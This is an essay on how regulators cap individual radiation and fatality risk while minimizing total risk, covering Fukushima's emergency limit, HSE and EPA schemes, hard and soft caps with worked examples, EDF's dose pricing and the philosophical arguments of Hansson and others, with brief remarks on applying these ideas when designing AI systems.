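Japan's emergency limit was 100 mSv when an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. Three days later the government raised it to 250 mSv for work at the site. Under the old limit, TEPCO, the plant's operator, would have had to withdraw experienced staff while the reactors were melting down. The new limit was still below the 500 to 1,000 mSv that the ICRP had advised for urgent rescue work. At 5% per sievert, the additional 150 mSv would add a risk of about 0.75% for a worker who received all of it.

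Six TEPCO employees exceeded even the new limit. The highest dose was nearly 680 mSv, mostly from inhaled radioactive iodine, which a badge on the outside of the body cannot measure. About 170 of the roughly 25,000 people who worked at the site in the first year and a half received more than 100 mSv. The government restored the old limit for most workers in December 2011 and for the last group of specialists at the end of April 2012.

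Japan therefore raised the cap within days, when keeping it would have done the most harm. The original limit still had some effect, because the great majority of workers stayed below it and the government later restored it. The six highest doses resulted mainly from failures of protection and measurement, which a stricter limit would not have prevented. Japan needed a rule for extreme cases, made before anyone was under pressure. It adopted one in 2016, when it wrote the 250 mSv limit into its regulations for trained workers who agree to take part in a future emergency.

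### Why one source may not use the whole allowance

Suppose five delivery firms send vans past the same house, and each adds 8 in 100,000 to the resident's yearly risk of injury. Every firm obeys a cap of 10 in 100,000 per firm, but together they add 40 in 100,000. A cap on the total protects the resident only if each firm has to stay within its share of that cap.

In *The basic safety standards for radiation protection*, an article for the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Gonzalez argues that each radiation source needs its own upper bound, set at a fraction of the dose limit. Dose constraints now serve as these bounds. Planners first discard any option that would give someone a dose above the constraint, then look for the best of the remaining options.

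For waste disposal, the ICRP recommends a constraint of no more than about 0.3 mSv a year for members of the public. At that level, a person could be exposed to three such sources and stay within the limit of 1 mSv a year. Where long-lived material may build up in the environment and nobody can reliably predict how much, the ICRP suggests a constraint of about 0.1 mSv a year on the dose from that material.

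Constraints for workers can instead be based on experience. An employer often knows what doses workers receive in a well-run operation, and can set the constraint at that level for a type of work such as industrial radiography. A worker's dose may exceed the constraint and still be well below the dose limit, but the excess suggests that the employer could manage the job better.

The Dutch policy limited each source to a tenth of the total risk allowed per person. This rule is easy to apply and keeps a person within the total limit even if ten sources each expose them to the maximum. But it may block a useful source even when the people near it are exposed to no other source. The Health Council found that the ICRP's approach leaves more room to balance health benefits against costs, though the regulator must then judge how many other sources might reach the same people.

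The American constraint on radioactive air emissions shows how far such a rule can differ from a limit. It is 0.1 mSv a year, and operators calculate the dose for a hypothetical person with the highest plausible exposure. Studies for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of 412 facilities found none above 0.1 mSv and most at or below 0.01 mSv. The NRC now proposes a constraint of 0.25 mSv. An operator who exceeded it would have to report the emissions and consider ways to reduce them. If the remedies cost more than they were worth, the operator could propose a higher constraint below the public dose limit.

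### Two other ways to pair a cap with further reduction

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, divides risks into three bands. It developed the bands for nuclear power stations in the late 1980s and extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

- Unacceptable: a yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public. The HSE would allow this only in exceptional circumstances.
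- Tolerable: the band below. People may bear the risk in return for the benefits of the activity, but the operator has to make it as low as reasonably practicable.
- Broadly acceptable: a yearly risk below about one in a million. The HSE does not usually ask for more, although the legal duty to take reasonable precautions remains.

In the middle band, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This test comes from a 1949 coal-mining case and is stricter than the cost-benefit rule for radiation, which has no such margin in favour of safety. The test's strictness partly makes up for a generous cap.

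A court ruling led the EPA to a similar structure. In a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had to decide, without considering cost, what level of a hazardous air pollutant was safe. The agency could weigh cost only afterwards, when it added the "ample margin of safety" that the Clean Air Act required. The EPA put this into practice in its 1989 rule on benzene, which causes leukaemia.

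In the first step, the EPA considers the most exposed person, whom it assumes to breathe the highest concentration near a source for 70 years. It presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 is acceptable for this person, but it can depart from that figure after considering how many people are at risk and how uncertain the estimates are. In the second step, it tries to bring as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of one in a million, taking account of cost and technical feasibility. Congress kept this approach when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990.

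Both schemes use a limit of one in 10,000 for the public, but the HSE means a risk per year and the EPA a risk per lifetime. The table converts the main caps to yearly risks. The harm is death in most rows but any cancer in the benzene rule. The ICRP figures assume a risk of 5% per sievert.

| Cap | Applies to | Yearly risk per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch policy, 1990 | Public, one source | 1 |
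| EPA benzene rule, first step | Public, one type of source | 1.4 |
| Dutch policy, 1990 | Public, all regulated sources | 10 |
| ICRP limit | Public, all regulated sources | 50 |
| HSE, edge of unacceptable | Public | 100 |
| HSE, edge of unacceptable | Workers | 1,000 |
| ICRP limit | Workers, all regulated sources | 1,000 |

Some of the spread is reasonable, since a cap on one source should be lower than a cap on all of them. But the HSE's cap for the public is ten times the Dutch cap on all sources combined. Careful regulators in rich countries have reached very different answers, so the designer of an AI system cannot look up the correct cap. The designer can at least state which harm, period and sources the cap covers.

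American regulators have not applied their own figures consistently. The NRC calculates that someone who received 0.1 mSv a year from air emissions for 70 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of 3.5 in 10,000. At the proposed 0.25 mSv a year, the added risk would be about 9 in 10,000. Both exceed the first step of the benzene rule. The NRC calls them a small fraction of the 20% risk of dying of cancer that people already face, but Sumner and Gilmour rejected this kind of comparison in the krypton case.

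### Meeting the cap with more workers

An employer can also keep every worker under the limit by hiring more people. The NRC acknowledges that nuclear operators sometimes "use additional workers to spread out the dose", usually during maintenance. At the West Valley reprocessing plant in New York, which operated from 1966 to 1972, the company brought in large numbers of temporary workers to do jobs in contaminated areas, sometimes for only minutes. The New York Times reported in 2011 that contractors made up 88% of the roughly 83,000 people who worked at Japan's nuclear power plants in the year before the Fukushima accident.

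Short-term workers are harder to protect because they move between employers. A contractor who has received 15 mSv at one plant may arrive at the next with no record of it. The ICRP therefore asks employers and plant operators to cooperate and to take a worker's previous doses into account.

The limit can also give workers a reason to hide their exposure, because those who reach it lose their work. In December 2011 an executive of a subcontractor at Fukushima had workers cover their dosimeters with lead to lower the recorded doses. French law tries to remove employers' incentive to use up a worker's annual allowance in a month, which would leave the worker unemployable in the industry. If a worker on a fixed-term contract receives more than a proportionate share of the annual limit, the employer must offer to extend the contract so that the worker's average exposure falls back within the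 limit.

It is less clear whether sharing the work raised the collective dose. There are good reasons to expect that it did, because each additional person receives some dose on the way in and out, and newcomers tend to work more slowly than people who know the job. Between 1973 and 1983, the number of workers with a measurable dose at American power reactors rose from about 15,000 to 86,000, according to the regulator's annual records. Their average dose fell from about 9 to 7 mSv, while the collective dose per reactor rose by more than a quarter.

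We would expect this pattern if operators were meeting the limit by adding people, but it has another explanation. Nearly all of the rise came after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when the regulator ordered extensive modifications to existing plants, and much of that work took place in radioactive areas. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare the collective dose for the same repair done by small and large crews.

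## Combining the two: hard caps, soft caps and what each costs

A cap on individual risk can rule out the option with the lowest total risk, as it did with the delivery vans. A planner can calculate how much the cap increases total risk.

### One objective, many limits

Let *x* be a policy and *r*ᵢ(*x*) the risk it gives to person *i*. The combined problem is to

minimize r₁(x) + … + rₙ(x), subject to rᵢ(x) ≤ L for every person i.

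The sum is the total risk and *L* is the cap. In this form the cap is hard, so the planner must reject any policy that puts even one person slightly above *L*, whatever it does for everyone else. The safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use dose limits this way, to mark out a "forbidden range" of individual doses. The Dutch policy of 1990 did the same with risk. The Health Council of the Netherlands pointed out that this test did not consider the benefits of a source.

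The ICRP (1983) set out the radiation version in Publication 37, its manual on cost-benefit analysis. The method adds a dose limit for each exposed person as a constraint on the usual cost-benefit calculation. In simple cases, the planner can take a shortcut by first finding the best level of protection without the limit, then checking the most exposed person's dose. The planner adds protection only if that dose is above the limit, and stops when it equals the limit.

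The shortcut works when everyone's dose rises and falls together, as happens when a shield is made thinner or thicker. It can fail when a measure moves dose from one group of people to another.

### Three policies for 1,000 people

Suppose an operator can choose between three policies that affect the same 1,000 people. The figures are illustrative yearly risks of death.

| Policy | Most exposed people | Everyone else | Expected deaths a year |
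|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 1 in 1,000 | 990 people at 1 in a million | 0.01099 |
| B | All 1,000 people at 2 in 100,000 | – | 0.02 |
| C | 100 people at 1 in 10,000 | 900 people at 5 in a million | 0.0145 |

An operator who wants the lowest total chooses A. One who wants the worst individual risk to be as low as possible chooses B. A hard cap of 1 in 10,000 rules out A, so the operator chooses C, which has a lower total than B.

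The cap therefore adds 0.0145 − 0.01099, or about 0.0035, expected deaths a year. That is one additional death every 285 years at this site, or three or four a year across 1,000 such sites. If A's ten exposed people are among C's hundred, moving from A to C lowers the risk of those ten by 90% and raises the risk of the other 990.

The operator can compare the extra deaths under C with the cost of other ways to meet the cap. Engström's range of α implied spending $1.3 to $3.4 million to prevent one case of serious harm. At that rate, preventing the extra deaths under C is worth about $4,600 to $12,000 a year. If shielding can bring A's ten people under the cap for less than this, it is better than switching to C.

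Lowering the cap by 1%, to 0.99 in 10,000, would put each of C's hundred people over it by one in a million. Only B would be left, and total expected deaths would rise from 0.0145 to 0.02 a year. That increase of 0.0055 is larger than the one caused by the original cap. Raising the cap from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 would not reduce the total, because A would still be over it. Hardly anyone can estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000 to within 1%, so an estimation error could easily determine whether B or C is chosen.

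### The cap as extra weight

The total jumps because the operator has only three policies to choose from. It would change smoothly if the operator could run one policy for part of the year and another for the rest.

If the cap is loosened to 4 in 10,000, and A's ten people are again among C's hundred, the operator can run A for a third of the year and C for the rest. The ten people then face a risk of exactly 4 in 10,000, and the total is 0.01333. If the regulator loosens the cap to 5 in 10,000, the operator can run A for four ninths of the year, and the total falls to 0.01294. The difference of 0.00039 is the cap's shadow price, which is how much the best achievable total improves when the cap is loosened by one unit, here 1 in 10,000.

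That small change adds 0.001 expected deaths among the ten people combined and prevents 0.00139 among everyone else. The cap stops the operator from going further, even though each additional expected death among the ten would prevent 1.39 among the others. An operator with no cap would gain nothing from this trade if it weighted risk to the ten 1.39 times as heavily as risk to everyone else.

Lagrange multipliers, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, give these weights in general. The planner attaches a multiplier λᵢ, which is zero or more, to each person's limit and minimizes

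Σ rᵢ + Σ λᵢ(rᵢ − L) = Σ (1 + λᵢ)rᵢ − L Σ λᵢ.

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the choice. The rest is the total risk, with each person's risk weighted by 1 + λᵢ. The multiplier λᵢ is zero for anyone below the cap, whose risk therefore has a weight of 1, and can be positive for people exactly at the cap. In the example it is 0.39 for each of the ten. The ten multipliers add up to 3.9, which is the shadow price per whole unit of risk. Multiplying by 1 in 10,000 gives the 0.00039 found above.

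For caps between 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the best blend combines B and C, and the shadow price is about 18 times as high. Even so, the 1% reduction makes little difference for an operator who can blend policies. The operator runs B for about five days a year and C for the rest, which adds 0.00007 expected deaths instead of 0.0055.

*Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) interprets the multipliers similarly for insurers that share losses. Each insurer has a cap on the loss it can absorb, and the multiplier on that cap is a scarcity price for the insurer's capacity.

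Extra weights can't always replace a cap when the operator has to pick a single policy. Suppose C's total were 0.0195. A cap of 1 in 10,000 would still select C, since B's total is higher, at 0.02. But any weight on the ten people high enough to make C beat A would also make B beat C, so the planner has to check each policy against the cap directly. For separate options, the ICRP suggests starting with one that gives the most exposed person enough protection, then testing more protective ones.

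### Sharing the burden by rotation

The operator could also keep policy A and change who bears the high risk. Divide the 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, and let each group spend a hundredth of the year in the exposed position. Each person's yearly risk is then

1/100 × 1/1,000 + 99/100 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

Everyone is well under the cap of 1 in 10,000, and the total is still 0.01099. Rotation gives every person a lower risk than B does, and its total is lower than C's. The operator needs only 11 of the 100 groups to meet the cap, since using ten would leave each exposed person just over it.

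On these numbers, the cap leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged, and people disagree about whether rotation makes the arrangement fairer. The result depends on risk being proportional to time in the exposed position and on newcomers being as safe there as the people they replace. The second condition is doubtful for short-term workers at nuclear plants. Handovers can also be dangerous. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, makes this point about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whose operators have to keep the transitions between operating states safe as well as the states themselves.

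The period of the cap also matters. Suppose the regulator replaced the yearly cap with a monthly cap one-twelfth as large, or about 0.8 in 100,000. A group that served its whole turn of three and a half days at once would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 that month and break the cap. It would have to split the turn between months.

### Where strict caps are inefficient

*Principles of protection* (Wikman-Svahn, Peterson and Hansson, 2006) presents a formal framework for comparing rules of this kind. It represents each option by its distribution of individual doses, which we can write as a list (*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ). A principle of protection ranks these lists from better to worse. The paper expresses principles from radiation protection, moral philosophy and welfare economics in this form and examines their formal properties.

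Three standard properties from welfare economics show how such a test works:

- Anonymity: exchanging two people's doses makes the distribution neither better nor worse.
- Efficiency: lowering someone's dose without raising anyone else's makes the distribution better.
- Aversion to inequality: moving some dose from a highly exposed person to a less exposed one makes the distribution better, provided the second person does not end up with more than the first had.

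Ranking distributions by collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, satisfies anonymity and efficiency but not aversion to inequality, because moving dose between people leaves the sum unchanged. A hard cap helps only where a transfer brings someone under the cap. If two distributions both keep everyone within the cap, their ranking still depends only on the sum.

The cap also creates an efficiency problem. Suppose one policy gives each of 1,000 people a risk of 2 in 10,000, and another gives each of them a risk of 1 in 100. Everyone is better off under the first, but both policies break a cap of 1 in 10,000. A rule that only forbids breaking the cap provides no way to choose between them.

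A hard cap can also greatly increase total risk. Suppose the cap is 1 in 10,000, and one policy gives one person a risk of 1.01 in 10,000 and everyone else none. The only alternative gives each of 1,000 people a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000. The cap requires the alternative, which has nearly 1,000 times as many expected deaths, because the first policy exceeds the limit for one person by one in a million. A regulator would probably grant an exemption here, but the cap would then no longer be absolute.

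Wikman-Svahn and colleagues concluded that applying individual dose constraints strictly can be inefficient. They proposed giving extra weight to doses above a limit, in proportion to the excess. In their analysis, this rule satisfied the efficiency properties better than the standard combination of principles, without giving up other desirable properties.

### How a soft cap works

Applied to risk, their proposal is a soft cap. The planner minimizes

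Σ rᵢ + w Σ max(0, rᵢ − L),

where *w* is the extra weight and max(0, *r*ᵢ − *L*) is the amount by which a person's risk exceeds *L*. Below *L*, each unit of risk counts once. Above it, each further unit counts 1 + *w* times.

With *L* at 1 in 10,000, nobody under B or C has any excess. Under A, ten people are each over by 9 in 10,000, for a total excess of 0.009. The scores are:

- A: 0.01099 + 0.009w
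- B: 0.02
- C: 0.0145

A loses to C once *w*, the weight on excess risk, exceeds 0.00351/0.009, or 0.39. This equals the multiplier for each of the ten people under the hard cap, because both measure how much the others' risk rises for each unit of risk taken off the ten.

The soft cap is also less sensitive to small changes. If *L* falls by 1%, C's hundred people have a total excess of only 0.0001. C would still beat B unless *w* were more than 55, and the weight at which C overtakes A barely changes. A soft cap with any reasonable weight would also allow the tiny excess of the one person at 1.01 in 10,000.

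To set *w*, the designer has to decide how much added risk to people below the threshold is acceptable in return for removing one unit of risk from someone above it. If the answer is two units, then *w* = 1. With a hard cap, the designer never states this exchange rate, though it can be read afterwards from the shadow price.

The weakness of a soft cap is that enough small benefits can outweigh any fixed *w*. Suppose the population in the example grows, while A still exposes ten people to a risk of 1 in 1,000 and C still exposes a hundred to 1 in 10,000. Each person added faces a risk of 1 in a million under A and 5 in a million under C. For C to be chosen, *w* must exceed 4.4 with 10,000 people and 444 with a million. A hard cap protects the ten people no matter how many others would benefit from exposing them.

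A designer can use both kinds of cap, such as a soft cap at 1 in 10,000 and a hard cap at 1 in 1,000. Radiation protection does something similar with its dose constraints and dose limits.

### Prices that rise with dose

The ICRP had a form of soft cap in its 1983 manual. It allowed planners to add a term that depends on individual doses to the usual cost of harm, α*S*:

Y = αS + β Σ Nⱼ f(Hⱼ).

Here *N*ⱼ is the number of people in group *j*, *H*ⱼ is their average dose and β is a price. The function *f* can rise faster than the dose. The ICRP argued for this term because aversion to risk may grow faster than the risk itself, and because doses near the limit cause anxiety and trouble for managers. It left the term out of its own worked examples.

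Utilities never widely adopted the β term. *The values and the uses of the reference monetary value* (2020) reports that no utility had reported a β value in any survey of the series, which began in the 1990s. The 2017 survey covered 220 reactors, of which 176 used a money value for dose. Among the utilities that answered that survey directly and had adopted a money value, about half used a set of α values, usually two or three, that rise with the worker's dose, and the other half used a single value.

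A common model for the rising values, which Engström describes, is

α(d) = α₀ × (d/d₀)ᵃ for doses above d₀,

with the basic price α₀ for doses below. The starting point *d*₀ is usually 1 mSv a year, the dose limit for the public, and the recommended exponent *a* is between 1.2 and 1.9. IAEA's *The ALARA programme* (2012), a set of training slides, shows how the French operator EDF used the model with a basic price of €19 per person-millisievert and an exponent of 1.5.

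| Worker's yearly dose | EDF's price per person-mSv | Model's price at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 mSv | €650 | €601 |
| 10–16 mSv | €1,300 | €1,216 |
| 16–20 mSv | €1,800 | €1,699 |

EDF's prices are therefore close to the model's prices for the most exposed worker in each band. A worker receiving 2 mSv gets far more protection than the formula requires, because the model's price at that dose is only €54.

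An exercise in the slides shows how the bands affect a decision. A team of scaffolders is due to receive 20 person-millisieverts on a job. One measure costs €500 and saves 2 person-millisieverts, and another costs €4,000 and saves a further 4. The cheap measure costs €250 per person-millisievert saved, so it is worth buying in any band. The expensive one costs €1,000 per person-millisievert saved. If the scaffolders average 8 mSv a year, EDF's price is €650 per person-millisievert and the operator should buy only the cheap measure. If they average 12 mSv, the price is €1,300 and it should buy both. On the linear model, the expensive measure prevents the same expected harm in either case, so the operator pays more at 12 mSv only because the scaffolders already receive higher doses.

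These prices are also relevant to the choice between A, B and C. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the most exposed people under A have the same risk as a worker who receives 20 mSv a year, and those under C have the same risk as a worker who receives 2 mSv a year. We can multiply each person's risk by the price for their dose and divide by the lowest price in the system, so that risk at the lowest price has a weight of 1.

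| Price system | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.015 | A |
| EDF's three bands | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.015 | C |
| Smooth model, exponent 1.5 | 0.895 | 0.020 | 0.033 | B |

The smooth model selects B because its penalty starts below 2 mSv and so also applies to C's hundred people. The weight on A's ten people is 89, far above the 1.39 needed to make C as good as A.

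Bands have their own drawback. If a planner multiplies each worker's whole dose by the band's price, as the slides recommend where individual doses are known, the cost doubles at the 10 mSv boundary. A dose of 10.1 mSv costs €13,130, and one of 9.9 mSv costs €6,435. Cutting 0.2 mSv would seem to save the operator almost €6,700, giving it an incentive to move workers just below the boundary. Charging the higher price only for the part of the dose above 10 mSv would avoid this.

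The survey also found practical objections. To choose the right price, the planner has to predict each worker's yearly dose, which depends on the jobs that person has just done and will do next. EDF has since given up its bands. *The evolution of the reference monetary value of the man.sievert* (2022) describes a simpler system with a single price of €4,500, or up to €7,000 for projects with other radiation protection benefits. EDF included a factor for risk aversion when it set the price. Workers in every band gain from the change, since €4,500 is well above the old maximum. But doses to the most exposed workers no longer carry a higher price, so the new price on its own would lead the operator back to A.

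Outside the workplace, many authorities have used lower prices for the lowest doses. A report for the NRC found that most countries' prices were 7 to 10 times lower for individual doses below about 1 mSv a year, on the assumption that society is less concerned about very small risks.

In a standard economic model, what people would pay for their own safety does not explain the rising prices. Eeckhoudt, Schieber and colleagues (1999), in *Monetary value of the man-sievert for public exposure versus worker exposure*, calculated that someone with a high initial risk would pay between 0.2% and 2% less for the same reduction than someone with a low one. They treated cancer as a large loss of wealth. Money is worth more to a person who has suffered the loss, so paying for protection hurts more when the loss is more likely.

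The direction of this effect depends on treating cancer as a loss of wealth. If money is worth less to someone who is dying, people at higher risk would pay more. But for risks this small, the effect is slight either way and cannot explain why prices nearly triple between 10 and 20 mSv. Those prices make sense as a judgement about fairness, and the operator should defend them as one.

### Priority to the worse off

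Prioritarianism is the view in moral philosophy that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A planner can apply a version of it to risk by minimizing the sum of a function that curves upwards, such as

r₁ᵖ + … + rₙᵖ, with p greater than 1.

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the total risk. As *p* rises, the largest risks count for more, and in the limit only the largest individual risk matters. In the example, the planner chooses A for *p* below about 1.10, C between 1.10 and 1.34, and B above that. For doses above 1 mSv, the smooth α model works like this formula with *p* between 2.2 and 2.9, so it gives very strong priority to the most exposed people.

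*Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) tested a non-linear way of combining individual risks on a disaster management problem. It reports a fair allocation of risk among the affected locations and some robustness to errors in the model of uncertainty.

Such a curve has no threshold to dispute, and a small change in someone's risk changes the score only slightly. But it gives very little weight to the risks of the safest people. With *p* = 2, a small increase for someone at 1 in a million counts a thousandth as much as the same increase for someone at 1 in 1,000. A planner using this curve would accept a large rise in expected deaths, spread across many low-risk people, to help the few at highest risk. A soft cap avoids this because every unit of risk below the threshold counts the same.

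Most prioritarians care about how well a person's life goes, and one risk is only a small part of that. A healthy, wealthy person might face a high risk from a policy and still be better off than a sick neighbour who faces a low one. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom (2019) add responsibility to the theory in *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk*. They would weight people by the well-being that would normally be expected given circumstances outside their control. Someone who is badly off because of a reckless choice would then get no extra weight for it. To apply either version, a planner would need to know much more about each person than a cap on risk requires.

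### When no option meets the cap

Suppose the regulator sets the cap at 1 in 100,000. None of the three policies meets it, and the constrained problem has no solution.

Rotation cannot solve the problem either. In *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, insurers can share a loss within their caps only if their combined capacity is at least as large as the biggest total loss. Likewise, the 1,000 people here, each capped at a risk of 1 in 100,000, have a combined allowance of 0.01 expected deaths. Policy A creates 0.01099, so at least one person must exceed the cap however the operator divides the risk.

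If a company cannot build a plant within the limits, the right response may be not to build it. But for a hospital that already has patients or a car already in traffic, stopping has its own risks, so every option may break the cap. The designer then needs a rule for choosing among them, and the obvious rules lead to different choices.

| Policy | People over the cap | Total excess | Largest excess for one person |
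|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.0099 | 99 in 100,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.0100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 100 | 0.0090 | 9 in 100,000 |
| A with rotation | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.1 in 100,000 |

If rotation is impossible, counting the people over the cap favours A, adding up the excess favours C, and looking at the worst-off person favours B. Counting people is the worst of these rules because it adds no further penalty for putting more risk on someone who is already over the cap.

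*Conformal Risk Sharing* (2026) uses a budget for the total excess in a related problem, where members of a group, such as a peer-to-peer insurance scheme, share costs. Each member has a guaranteed maximum contribution. With limited data, it is typically impossible to find a new sharing rule that raises nobody's maximum, so the method ignores rises below a set size and limits the total of the rest.

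Radiation protection handles the problem by replacing the cap with a target. In emergencies and in places that are already contaminated, the ICRP uses "reference levels" instead of dose constraints. Engström explains that if a dose is above the reference level, the people in charge should try to reduce it to below that level if possible, but exceeding the level doesn't rule an option out.

A soft cap gives an AI system a similar fallback because it ranks every option, including those over the threshold. With the threshold at 1 in 100,000, the system would choose A if the weight *w* is below 3.9 and C if it is higher. A designer who cares most about the worst-off person would need to minimize the largest excess instead, which would select B.

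Dropping the cap altogether when no option meets it would be a serious mistake. If the cap were 1.9 in 100,000, B would miss it by one in a million. A system that then minimized only the total risk would choose A and expose ten people to more than fifty times the cap. The designer should decide in advance what the system does when no option meets the cap, and have it report each breach to someone who can add options or change the cap.

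## Moral reasons for keeping both rules

Choosing among policies A, B and C meant deciding how much extra risk many people should bear to protect a few. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, discusses the radiation version of this problem in *Ethics and radiation protection* (2007). He connects the conflict between protecting individuals and optimizing for the group to long-standing issues in moral philosophy. He adds that philosophers can learn from radiation protectors about "pragmatic solutions to problems that may be intractable in principle".

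Both this and the history of the two rules suggest that pairing a cap with optimization is a working compromise. The ICRP combined the rules in 1977, and by its own account, its documents hardly addressed ethics as a separate subject until Publication 138 (Cho, Cantone and colleagues, 2018).

Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004) contrasts conventional risk analysis, which accepts an option if its total benefits across all people outweigh its total risks, with the ethics of clinical trials, which requires the benefits to each participant to outweigh that participant's risks. Hansson attributes the difference to tradition and social relations, and finds little explicit argument for it. Combining the two rules can still be justified if each avoids a moral objection to the other.

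### Why minimizing the total is not enough

Over many decisions, minimizing total risk reliably saves lives. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a region that expects 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, random variation averages out, so about 100 more people a year would die without the law. The argument is weaker for a single decision about a rare event. A 0.1% chance of killing 50 people means fewer expected deaths than a 10% chance of killing one, but someone who faces this choice only once cannot know which option will kill fewer. A fleet of cars that repeats the same manoeuvre millions of times is much closer to the seat-belt case.

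Hansson thinks a rational person may still refuse to minimize the total. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory and only one repairman can stop it. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90% risk of dying in an explosion. If the manager releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Sending the repairman gives 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas gives 10. Hansson argues that the manager may reasonably release the gas, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Many people would think that respecting one person's rights doesn't justify about nine more expected deaths. Sending him would be easier to justify if he volunteered, and the ICRP likewise lifts its limits for rescuers on the condition that they volunteer.

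Hansson's verdict rests on an idea that philosophers, following John Rawls, call the separateness of persons. One person can sensibly accept a risk in return for a benefit, but the repairman gains nothing if he dies and his neighbours live. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's related point that when two people have equally bad toothaches, nobody suffers twice the pain. This is a good reason not to treat a group as one large person. But the number of victims still matters, because ten deaths are worse than one even though each victim dies only once.

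Sumner and Gilmour make a similar complaint about the principle of justification, which requires an activity to do more good than harm overall. They regard it as utilitarian, meaning that it judges an activity by the sum of its good and bad effects on everyone. In the krypton case, the operator saves the cost of removing the gas, while the people who die almost certainly live outside Britain and gain nothing financially. Sumner and Gilmour contrast the operator with a doctor who can save only one of two kidney patients and chooses the younger. The doctor has to leave one patient untreated, but the operator is under no such constraint. People also cannot opt out of exposure to krypton in the air the way they can decline to become miners.

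Sumner and Gilmour conclude that anyone who rejects utilitarianism can accept only a discharge of zero. This doesn't follow, because there are other ways to justify a small risk to the person who bears it. The same reasoning would rule out driving, which puts pedestrians at risk whether or not they own a car. Sumner and Gilmour also allow a careful comparison of the deaths expected from a nuclear and a coal-fired power station, which requires adding up the expected deaths from each.

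Shrader-Frechette and Persson (2001), in *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection*, describe a less drastic position. They say egalitarians presume that everyone deserves equal protection, and that any departure from it must be justified. Merit, special needs or compensation might justify one, but a larger benefit for other people does not. On this view, the resident of the street with all the delivery vans can ask what the city offers in return.

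Shrader-Frechette and Persson suggest that compensation and consent could resolve much of the dispute between equity and efficiency. But they note that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that no amount of money can make up for some losses, and death is the clearest case. Compensation therefore works best for harms that people survive. A payment can make a small risk fairer, but it is a poor substitute for a cap on each person's risk when the risk of death is high.

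### Why a cap is not enough

The gas leak also shows the weakness of a cap. A cap of 1 in 1,000 would forbid the manager from sending the repairman but allow the release, which would be expected to kill ten people. It would still allow the release if a million people lived nearby and 1,000 of them were expected to die.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler makes this point about American regulators. *Against "Individual Risk"* (Adler 2005) compares three hazards that each give every exposed person a one-in-a-million risk of death. The last column assumes that the deaths are independent.

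| Hazard | People exposed | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste dump | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Workplace chemical | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| Chemical in drinking water | 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

A regulator who looks only at individual risk has to treat the three alike. Bo Lindell, a former ICRP chairman whom Sumner and Gilmour quote, thought that even people who accept their own small risk may regret or resent knowing that somebody will be harmed. An activity may therefore be unacceptable even if everyone accepts their own risk from it.

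A cap alone also gives people whose risk falls below it no grounds for complaint. Suppose a factory could remove a neighbour's risk of 1 in 100,000 by buying a new filter, but doesn't. If the cap is 1 in 10,000, the factory has obeyed it. Yet the neighbour bears a real risk for almost no reason, and the small size of the risk doesn't justify imposing it.

### A right that a fair system can override

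Hansson would say that the factory has infringed the neighbour's rights. He holds that people have a right not to have their health or property put at risk by others' actions, unless there are good enough reasons to override it. If the right were absolute, any resident could stop everyone else in town from driving.

Hansson rejects relaxing the right by ignoring risks below some probability. He follows the philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed out that in the rights tradition even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. Because this tradition sets no minimum size of harm, it has no obvious way to choose a minimum probability. Hansson accepts that a small chance of a large harm may deserve different treatment from a small harm, but he argues that any threshold would have to come from outside the theory of rights. The history of radiation limits supports him, because regulators based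 their numbers on comparisons with other jobs and judgements about what people would tolerate.

He reaches his own proposal through five rules for when one person may expose another to a risk.

1. A greater benefit to anyone outweighs the risk. This lets some people profit from putting others in danger.
2. A greater benefit to the exposed person outweighs the risk. This would stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey.
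3. Rule 2 is met, or several people face the same risk under a system that benefits the exposed person. Drivers can now accept one another's driving. But two people who each live near a factory that makes what the other one uses still cannot exchange their different risks.
4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This permits the exchange between the factories' neighbours, but also a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
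5. Rule 4 is met, and the system is also equitable, so the exposed person gets a fair share of its advantages.

Hansson calls the fifth rule preliminary. Unlike a fixed cap, it depends on what exposed people receive as well as on the size of their risk. The krypton risk of one in 700 million is below any cap in use, but under Hansson's rule the discharge is acceptable only if the people abroad who breathe the gas get a fair share of the benefits from a wider exchange of risks. That exchange might include products whose manufacture puts British people at risk.

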